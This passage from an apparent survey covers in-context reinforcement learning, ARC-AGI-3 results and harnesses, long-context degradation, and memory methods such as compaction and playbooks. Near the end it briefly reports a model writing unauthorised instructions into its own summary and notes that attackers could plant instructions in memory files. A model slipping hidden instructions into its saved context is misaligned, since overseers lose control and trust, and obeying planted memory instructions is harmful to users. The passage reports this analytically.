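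The learner's own choices also determine what it finds out. Suppose a gambler has pulled arm A ten times and won six times, and has pulled arm B once and lost. Someone who always plays the arm with the better record will never touch B again, although an arm that pays 80% of the time loses its first pull one time in five. UCB, one of the hand-designed methods that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. A common version scores each arm by

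$$\bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the arm's average reward, $n$ the number of times the player has tried it and $t$ the total number of pulls. Here A scores about 1.29 and B about 2.19, so UCB tries B again.

When a reward arrives only after fifty moves, the learner must also work out which moves led to it, a problem known as credit assignment. It then has to change its behavior. This may be difficult for a network trained to continue the patterns in its input, since a record full of bad moves could lead it to predict more bad moves.

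### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this tendency in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. If the context shows steady improvement, a model that continues the pattern will improve too. Their method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent from scratch on one task and save everything it saw, did and earned, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. Repeat this for thousands of runs on randomly chosen tasks.
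2. Cut stretches from these histories that are long enough to span several episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it. With $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ as the history of run $n$ up to that point, the loss is
$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right).$$
4. Freeze the weights, choose a new task and let the transformer act, starting with an empty context. Its own moves and rewards fill the context, and the oldest drop out when there is no more room.

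The original agent usually plays a little better than it did a few episodes earlier, so to predict its next move accurately, the transformer has to play slightly better than the player in its context. These better moves then enter the context, and the transformer's next prediction builds on them.

One test, Dark Room, starts the agent at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid. The agent knows its own position but can't see the goal, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal square. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. In a harder variant, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions appeared in training. A third test, Watermaze, shows the agent a three-dimensional maze as images.

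The frozen transformer's reward rose over successive episodes in all of these environments. It matched RL² (Duan and colleagues), which had trained in the environment for a billion steps, on the dark-room tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. It also needed less experience than the agents it had imitated, although those agents ended up slightly better. Training it on only every tenth episode of a history also made it learn faster, presumably because each recorded episode then improved more on the one before.

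Two comparisons support the explanation. A transformer trained in the same way but only on expert play mostly failed to explore or improve, so the record of improvement in the training data mattered. Context length also mattered. Improvement began to appear when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

### Reading off the goal

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a much simpler explanation of the dark-room results. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so the model needs no general method for learning from reward. It can wander until the context contains a rewarded episode, then return to the place where the reward came. According to the post, training on expert play failed because every expert episode ends in success, so the model gets no training in responding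 to failure.

This resembles the task recognition of Pan and colleagues, except that the model has to produce its own demonstration by trial and error. The objection seems right about Dark Room. A bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues is somewhat harder to explain this way. Rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms during training and mostly from even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed to adapt. Still, a rule such as "stay with an arm that has given a reward" would also work after the switch.

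As a better test, the post proposes training the model on Dark Room and then giving it a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. A commenter adds that two to four episodes are enough only in simple, predictable worlds. Where outcomes are random, an agent has to estimate the odds from many observations, which it can't do if those observations keep dropping out of its context. It is also unclear whether fixed weights could imitate a learning process lasting millions of steps.

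### Wider ranges of tasks

If narrow training tasks produce narrow rules, more varied tasks should make the network learn more general ones, as they did in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) took this approach, using reinforcement learning to train an agent, AdA, on a vast set of tasks in a simulated 3D world. With its weights frozen, AdA solved unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did. The team reports that the agent tested hypotheses and then used what it had found.

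The paper attributes this to a large and smoothly varied range of tasks, a large attention-based memory, and a curriculum of tasks continually selected to be at the limit of the agent's ability. AdA answers part of the LessWrong objection, because its test tasks had different dynamics and not just different goal positions. But they came from the same simulated world as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that the agent could learn in an unrelated world.

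*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) extended Algorithm Distillation to a single model for several domains and found it competitive with imitating experts. The follow-up, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switched to the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer. This method trains a model to predict the best action from a record of past interactions, whereas Algorithm Distillation trains it to predict the next action of an improving agent. Trained on hundreds of tasks, the new model made clear gains on tasks it had not seen and improved on the original *Vintix*.

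### Early tests of language models

All of these networks were trained specifically to learn from reward. Language models without such training did badly at first. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, using many different prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of past results prepared by an outside program. With the summary, the model didn't have to tally the results itself, so the other combinations may have failed partly because the models lost count.

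In *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models classification tasks and showed them only their own past guesses and the resulting rewards. The plain version failed because the models didn't explore enough. Performance improved greatly when the researchers kept only the successful guesses and included a different random selection of them in each prompt. However, such a prompt is just a list of correct demonstrations that the model produced itself, and the selection procedure did part of the exploration and credit assignment for the model.

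In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) left good and bad attempts in the prompt, each with a numerical score. As the attempts accumulated, the models' answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. This is closer to real trial-and-error learning, since the model had to decide for itself what to repeat and what to avoid. But the model was retrying the same problem, so it could have improved by ruling out failed answers, without learning anything useful for the next problem.

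*EvaLearn* (2025) tested whether solving earlier problems helps models solve later ones. It arranged 648 problems into 182 sequences, each with problems of one type, and had models solve them in order. Some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved along the sequence, while others gained little or got worse. Models that were better at isolated problems were not consistently better at learning from earlier problems.

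*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) compared models with eight human participants on word-based games that reward strategy. The models got better with experience, but more slowly and less steadily than the people. Eight participants are too few for a precise comparison, and newer models have since produced considerably different results on another test that includes human players.

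### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that test whether a newcomer can work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls include up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

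Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learnt so far, so the games also involve the third feature of learning over time, that later learning builds on earlier learning. To rule out lucky wins, the designers generally required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some luck in the opening levels.

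Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished it on their first encounter. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions a player needs, since wasted actions suggest that the player hasn't understood the game. Let $h_l$ be roughly the median number of actions among people who completed level $l$, and $a_l$ the model's number. For a game with $n$ levels,

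$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{1\cdot S_1 + 2\cdot S_2 + \dots + n\cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}.$$

An unfinished level counts as zero, and credit for beating the human figure is capped. The final score is the average of $E$ over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

In a five-level game, a model might match people on level 1, need twice as many actions as they do on levels 2 and 3, and then get stuck. Its level scores would be 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so it would get $(1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/15$, or 15%, for completing three of the five levels. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. But even a model that completed only the first level of every such game, using four times as many actions as people needed, would score about 0.4%.

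### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best models were at about that level when the test came out in March 2026. In the foundation's April revision of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are for the semi-private set of 55 games, which the foundation does not publish.

In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. According to ARC Prize, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, stronger logical reasoning let the model explore and plan more independently. Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra, including equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

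OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and the company partly blamed the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the model's reasoning between turns and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that it can continue. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

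ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways in September. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
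|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the gain was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The article also notes that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the most.

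The difference between the two columns is more informative about in-context learning than the record score. Both columns used the same weights, so the gap must come from how each harness handled the session. The gap was still 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping more of the conversation itself.

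### Did Astra learn the games or already know how to play them?

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that worked out the rules of a game generally went on to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

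Astra's notes show some of what it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

In a separate test with a tool for running code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze. As the game introduced new elements, Astra added programs for combat, for moving guards, and for checking its predictions against what happened. This is a good example of later learning building on earlier learning, although the tool stored part of the result outside the context window.

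So Astra learned within the session. It could hardly have known the rules of unpublished games, and random play would seldom have got it through them. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. But that efficiency came from training. The test stayed the same between March and September while the models changed, so the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% measures how much better developers became at producing models that can learn this way.

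Part of the rise could also come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles. Gemini 3 once used the correct match between numbers and colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers could likewise generate large numbers of games resembling ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The foundation, which calls this overfitting, tries to discount it and has made the private games different from the public ones. We can't tell from a score alone how well these precautions worked.

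A more direct test would compare the number of actions a model takes on the fourth level of a game when it starts there with an empty context and when it has already played the first three levels. The difference would be the benefit of what it learnt in the session. The comparison between harnesses comes close to this, but both harnesses let the model keep something from earlier levels.

The games are also short and predictable. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, every action has a fixed effect, and each game has a definite end. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result doesn't make it a human-level general intelligence. The test scores each game separately, so it doesn't measure whether playing fifty games makes a model quicker at the fifty-first.

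### Training models to use a second attempt

Standard reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for each attempt separately. An attempt that fails but reveals how the task works gets no reward, so training does little to encourage exploration. RL² had avoided this by training the network to maximize its total reward over several episodes. In 2025, researchers began to apply the same idea to language models.

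In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model makes several attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each. Training credits every attempt with a share of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight rewards from later attempts get. Suppose the first attempt fails and the second succeeds with a reward of 1. If each attempt is credited only with its own reward, the first is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth 0.9, so training also reinforces the exploration that made the success possible.

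The paper reports gains of 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated online shop, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on varied tasks that require gathering information, and found that the resulting strategies transferred to tasks outside the training set. In both cases, training changes the weights so that the model explores better, while what it learns about a particular task stays in its context.

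## What limits learning over a long session?

People finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes but take months to learn a job. If learning in context accumulates, a model should keep improving as the record of its work grows. But a longer record also contains more outdated facts and old mistakes, and the model has to search more text to find what it needs.

### How much of the window can a model use?

Several leading models of 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists that size for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6. The effective context length is often shorter and depends on the task.

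In the classic test, researchers hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text (the "haystack") and ask a question about it. The question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching words, much as an induction head does. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to link the opera house to Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, so the model also has to link Dresden to Saxony.

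They also gave effective length a definition. If $S_0$ is a model's score on short inputs and $S(L)$ its score on inputs of $L$ tokens, then

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : S(L) > 0.85\,S_0\}.$$

GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs, so its threshold was 84.4%. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, which is below that threshold, so its effective length was well short of its 128,000-token window. For most of the other models, scores fell by more than half between short inputs and 32,000 tokens.

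Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and plain recall has improved a lot since then. *LEAPS* (2026) tested commercial models on 512,000 tokens and found that they now score about the same on recall tests. Scores still varied on GraphWalks, where a model traces connections through a long list of links, and on MRCR, where it must reproduce one of several nearly identical items from a long conversation. The open model GPT-OSS-120B lost between two-fifths and almost three-quarters of its score, depending on the test, as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

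*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested models on questions about real-world graphs, with inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000. Neither model's change was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a real 11-point drop for Gemini. The shortest input was 200,000 tokens, so the scores don't show how much accuracy the models had already lost by that length. Luna's scores may have stayed flat because the task was hard for it at every length.

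A model can also get the right answer by guessing. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends the NoLiMa set-up to a million characters, therefore requires the model to cite the sentence it used.

According to *LEAPS*, even GraphWalks and MRCR test only recall. A model needs good recall to learn from a long record, but it could do well on these tests without improving at anything during a session.

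### Old values that get in the way

Suppose a shop's log contains this line:

> apples: 40, pears: 12, apples: 37, plums: 25, pears: 9, apples: 31

The shop now has 31 apples. But there are three earlier uses of "apples" for an induction head to match, followed by 40, 37 and 31. Matching alone doesn't distinguish the last number from the other two, so the model also has to use the order of the entries.

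Suppose it does, and the latest entry matches 20 times as strongly as each older one. With $n$ entries for apples, the latest then gets $20/(20 + n - 1)$ of the attention, which is 91% with 3 entries, 51% with 20, 17% with 100 and 5% with 400. The current figure therefore becomes harder for the model to retrieve as the shop updates its stock more often.

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for older memories disrupting the recall of newer ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it. Each model read between 3 and 400 values for each of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", in mixed order, and then had to report the last value in each category. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per category, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Medium-sized models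 started with perfect scores, but all but one were down to 0% at 400 values per category. The largest models declined more slowly.

Most errors were old values. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one, but as updates increased, they gave much older values and eventually some that had never appeared. The attention calculation above would produce a similar curve, because the share falls almost linearly with the logarithm of $n$ over its middle range. But Wang and Sun didn't look inside the models, so this is only a possible mechanism.

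More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the text at a fixed length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it tracked two categories but less than 5% of the time when it tracked all 46, so length alone can't explain the drop. However, the test varies how many categories the model has to track, not how many outdated values compete with each answer, so it isn't a pure measure of interference.

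Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but the length of the context window made no significant difference. Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation in resistance.

In the experiments on people that Wang and Sun cite, old values disrupt recall too, but unlike in models, further updates do little more harm after a certain point. This may be because people detach an old value from its label when they learn a new one. People can also partly set old information aside when told to. The comparison is about how recall changes as updates accumulate, rather than how much people remember overall. Hardly anyone could remember the latest values of 46 categories after thousands of updates without taking notes.

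Telling the models to forget all previous values of a category was much less effective. It raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered around values given just before the instruction. Models could also say correctly that the answer was at the end of the list and still give a wrong answer.

Wang and Sun found that it worked better to insert a fake exchange, with a question about the current values, a made-up answer attributed to the model and the start of a new list. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the break reduces the influence of everything before it, so it's a poor solution when some older information still matters.

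All of these tests ended in May 2025, so current models may do much better, but there is newer evidence that similarity still matters. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer, and added either random passages or ones that a search had picked out as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages lowered NoLiMa scores more, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. This is a problem for learning on the job, because a record of similar work is full of such near-matches.

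### Agents that derail

In a long session, an agent also has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, a model tries to make a profit running a simulated vending-machine business. Models sometimes derailed and lost large sums well before their context windows were full, according to an essay on very long inputs by the research organisation Epoch AI, so a lack of space can't have caused these failures.

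That is weak evidence about newer models. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept more of the session, so a longer record can help a strong model. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, so the result doesn't show that such a model would stay on course for weeks.

One suspected reason for derailment is that mistakes in the context cause more mistakes. Epoch AI observes that models can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, and that users then feel they have to start a new chat. The explanation is plausible because these models are trained to continue the patterns in their input.

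But agents would fail more often in long runs even if earlier mistakes didn't make later ones more likely. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps and a 0.7% chance of getting through 500. To show that mistakes lead to more mistakes, researchers would have to give a model the same task at the same point in a session, once after a history with mistakes and once after a history without them, and compare its error rates.

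Old mistakes don't have to be harmful. In experiments by Song and colleagues, models improved with their bad attempts still in the prompt, each marked with a low score. An undetected mistake is probably more dangerous, since it looks like any other part of the record.

### Demonstrations that made a model worse

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding worked solutions to the prompt made a model much less accurate. Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 87.5% of problems from the mathematics test MATH500 without any worked solutions. It solved 68.1% with three chosen at random, and 26.5% with three that a search had picked out as similar to the problem.

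The similar demonstrations came from harder problems and had much longer solutions.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length in tokens | Correct | Answered a demonstration instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One similar | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three similar | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the long context impaired the model's reasoning and that the demonstrations distracted it from the question. The figures point mainly to distraction. Excluding answers to the wrong question, the model was right about 80% of the time with one similar demonstration and 74% with three. About 40 of the 42 points lost therefore came from answering the wrong question. Cutting the demonstrations from three to one shortened the context, but it also removed two problems that the model could confuse with the real one, so the comparison doesn't isolate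 the effect of length.

The collapse didn't occur in three other combinations of model and task, where replacing random demonstrations with similar ones changed the score by less than 4 points.

In a more controlled test, each demonstration was a reworded version of the test problem, solved the same way. One demonstration helped a lot. Repeating it helped a little more at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy eventually fell below its level with no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone is enough to cause harm. Repetition didn't add irrelevant material, but it may have made the model more likely to answer the demonstration problem again, and this test doesn't rule that out.

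### Why does performance fall with length?

One explanation is that attention has to spread over more tokens. Suppose one token is relevant, and its score exceeds the scores of $N$ irrelevant ones by $s$. Its share of the attention is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + N}.$$

With $s = 6.9$, the relevant token's share of attention is about 50% among a thousand irrelevant tokens but only 0.1% among a million. For the token to keep half of the attention, $s$ has to rise by 2.3 every time the text becomes ten times longer. A model can learn to make such sharp distinctions when the relevant token is easy to recognise, which may be why plain recall now works so well. Distinguishing the relevant token is harder when many tokens match almost equally well.

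Removing text should therefore help, and *UNREAL* found that it did. On a set of generation tasks called LOFT, models did better with selected passages than with the full text, however many passages they received. But poor retrieval may not be the only problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that performance falls as the context gets longer, even when the model retrieves everything it needs.

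A second explanation is that long distances between tokens are too rare in training. Most current models use a method called RoPE, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens therefore depends on how far apart they are. In a full training window, the fraction of token pairs separated by more than a fraction $f$ of the window is about $(1-f)^2$. Only 1% of pairs are more than 90% of a window apart, and documents shorter than that contain none.

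*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested this by adjusting the position encoding according to the question. On NoLiMa, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. So the encoding matters, but the model still lost 48% of its score between the two lengths, compared with 53% without the adjustment. Modarressi and colleagues also kept the needle at the same distance from the question while making the rest of the text longer. Accuracy on the harder questions still fell, which unfamiliar distances between the needle and the question can't explain.

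Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that performance may decline when a company trains a model on short inputs and then serves it with longer ones. He sees no fundamental barrier to making longer contexts work and considers training and serving them engineering problems.

Some models have such a gap. The developers of Qwen3.6-27B give its native window as 262,000 tokens and say users can extend it to about a million. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of about 74,000 tokens scored zero on every MRCR item longer than 2 million, even with a method for stretching its position encoding. But its training items had two needles and the test items had eight, so length wasn't the only change.

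Training length probably can't explain all of the decline. Ministral's collapse happened at 11,000 tokens, which is short for a 2026 model, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell even when the length of the text stayed the same. Training on longer inputs may also lower performance on short tasks, as it did in the small models of Uzunoglu and colleagues. Amodei offered his explanation as a possibility and cited no experiment. The best test would be to train otherwise identical models on inputs of different lengths and see whether the decline starts later in those trained on longer ones.

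The last explanation is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so each token passes through the same number whether the context has a hundred tokens or a million. Suppose a model has to track a ball hidden under one of several numbered cups through a log of 500 swaps. If it handled one swap per layer, a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, would run out after 96 swaps. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would take nine rounds. But a long enough log would still need more rounds than the model has layers.

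Written reasoning avoids this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, every forward pass has to work out only one swap, and the next pass starts again from the first layer with the result in its input. However, the model then has to write 500 short steps, which take up room in the context.

If depth were the main problem, reasoning should help most with tasks that take several steps. The evidence roughly fits this prediction. Written reasoning improved the NoLiMa results, though it didn't stop the decline. In Wang and Sun's comparison, only one of four reasoning models was better at reporting the latest values than a similar model that didn't reason. That task needs no chain of deductions, so extra steps offer little. Neither experiment tested depth directly, as a comparison of models with different numbers of layers would.

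### What long inputs cost

Long sessions are also expensive. The number of comparisons in standard attention grows with the square of the session's length, so the second half of a session takes three times as many as the first. The cache also takes up more memory as the session goes on. Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind decided against releasing the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run.

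Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning how to Forget*, survey the main ways to reduce these costs. Most of them give something up.

| Method | Saves | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads share keys and values | Memory | Separate keys and values for each head |
| Store numbers in 8 or 4 bits | Memory | Precision |
| Keep a cache of fixed size and overwrite old entries | Memory and computation | The keys and values of overwritten tokens |
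| Let each token attend only to a selection of earlier ones | Computation | Comparisons with the other tokens |
| Replace the cache with a fixed-size state, as in recurrent networks | Memory and computation | A separate record of each token |
| Spread the cache over several devices | Memory on each device | No information, but it needs more hardware |

For each new token, DeepSeek's sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens to attend to. If that number is 2,000, a million-token input needs about 2 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. According to *CypherTurn* (2026), DeepSeek's V3.2 model, which uses this method, is comparable in quality to its predecessor with full attention. The model still has to store the whole cache, because a later token may select any part of it.

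Overwriting saves memory too, but then the software has to decide what to discard. A method called H2O adds up the attention each token has received since it entered the cache,

$$\phi_j = \sum_i a_{ij},$$

and overwrites the tokens with the lowest totals. This favours old tokens, which have had more time to collect attention, so Seeger and colleagues also tried dividing the total by the time spent in the cache.

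They also found that models fine-tuned with full attention often did significantly worse with a limited cache than models fine-tuned with that limit in place. Amodei described the same kind of mismatch between training and use, but in the length of the input rather than the form of attention.

For an agent that learns over a long session, how much attention a piece of text has received is a risky guide to whether the agent will need it later. A manager might mention on Monday that one supplier is closed in August. If nobody orders from that supplier until the end of July, the software may already have overwritten the sentence because it received so little attention, while an outdated stock figure that the agent consulted all week could still be there.

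## Can what is learnt in a session be kept?

The software normally discards a session's cache when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights with an empty window. To carry anything over, the software has to save text, cache entries or a change to the weights.

### Summaries and memory files

Text is the easiest to save, and people can read and correct it. An agent may also need saved text during a job too long for its context window. In compaction, once the context reaches a set length, the harness has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor both do this (Shao, Shen and colleagues, *Context Language Models*, 2026). Cursor's developers also trained their own model, Composer, to work well with such summaries.

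An agent can also write notes to a file and search them later, which keeps details out of the window until it needs them. In experiments by Aycock and colleagues, 800 tokens of well-chosen examples did better than the whole grammar book for translation into Kalamang, which suggests that this approach can work well. But the agent has to realise that it should look something up, and the search has to find it.

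To see how these methods fail, Shao and colleagues built ContextBench, a set of tasks that require hardly any reasoning or knowledge. In one task, the model has to keep certain passages word for word, and in another it has to update a sudoku board as a user sends moves. They limited GPT-5.4 to 32,000 tokens and gave it up to 24 times that much input.

On two tasks with large stored values and logs, summaries lost or invented details, and standard coding tools could copy material to a file but couldn't remove it from the context window. None of the existing methods got everything right.

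### Models that edit their own context

The context of an ordinary model only grows. If $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$, $f_\theta(c_t)$ the model's output and $\oplus$ means joining two texts, then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f_\theta(c_t).$$

A Context Language Model's output can determine its entire next context, $c_{t+1} = f_\theta(c_t)$. Shao and colleagues put the context in a file that the model can edit with ordinary shell commands, and any change takes effect on the next turn. In one run, a model coordinating other agents kept a scoreboard of their progress. It edited the scoreboard 163 times and kept its context at only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

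This worked in large models without further training. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% when it edited its own context and about 53% with Codex-style summaries, the best alternative. On software tasks lasting up to 12 hours, context editing scored 44.6, compared with 42.3 for summaries, and used 59% less computation.

Most of these tests limited the context to 32,000 tokens, an eighth of what Qwen3.6-27B can take natively, so they exaggerate how often a model has to discard something. In one test with a limit of 272,000 tokens, six agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on connected software libraries for a day, and the resulting speed-up was 65% greater than with summaries at the same cost.

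Before training, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored lower on BrowseComp-Plus when it edited its own context (28.8%) than when it used summaries (34.7%). Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 42.5% with editing and 42.1% with summaries, and editing needed about 40% less computation.

*Editing as Language* (2026) gives the model less freedom. It divides the context into blocks with addresses and trains agents to drop, rewrite or append blocks. The editing instructions don't stay in the context.

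### Playbooks

A summary usually serves one job, whereas a playbook is a document of advice that an agent can reuse on later jobs and revise as it gains experience. Shao and colleagues produced playbooks for managing context. In each round, an agent attempted a set of training tasks, and a second model read the records and proposed new versions of the advice. The researchers tested these versions on separate tasks and kept the best one for the next round.

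The final documents raised accuracy on new ContextBench tasks by up to 35.9 points without changing the weights. In one set of runs, the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the advice for Qwen3.6-27B, so some of the gain may have come from what Fable already knew. But accuracy also rose when Claude Opus 5 wrote advice for itself.

Saved text can also preserve mistakes. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own summary, and these later affected its work. An attacker who gets an instruction into a memory file could similarly affect every session that loads it.

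### What text leaves out

The model has to write a summary before it knows which details will matter. If the summary leaves out that a supplier closes in August, that fact is lost unless the full record still exists.

Some of what a model gains from context is also hard to put into a note. In the many-shot experiments of Bertsch and colleagues, accuracy kept rising over hundreds of examples, largely because the model could attend to similar examples when labelling each new message. Replacing the examples with a page of rules about 151 labels would probably lose much of that benefit.

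But writing something down can also make it more useful. The Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested did badly when they had to infer a grid of words from a walk, yet solved the same task almost perfectly when the text gave the coordinates.

The cache can hold information from text that has been removed from the context. Suppose a context contains passages A, B and C, and the model replaces B. The keys and values for C still contain information from the old B, because the model computed them while B was in the context. Standard software recomputes them after the edit. Shao and colleagues kept them instead, which saved 35% of the server's computation without lowering accuracy. They suggest that the leftover information may sometimes help.

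### Cartridges

The simplest way to preserve a text's exact effect is to save its whole cache. The model then doesn't have to read the text again, but the cache still takes up a lot of memory during use. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of tokens per second Llama 8B could produce on a single H100 graphics processor fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

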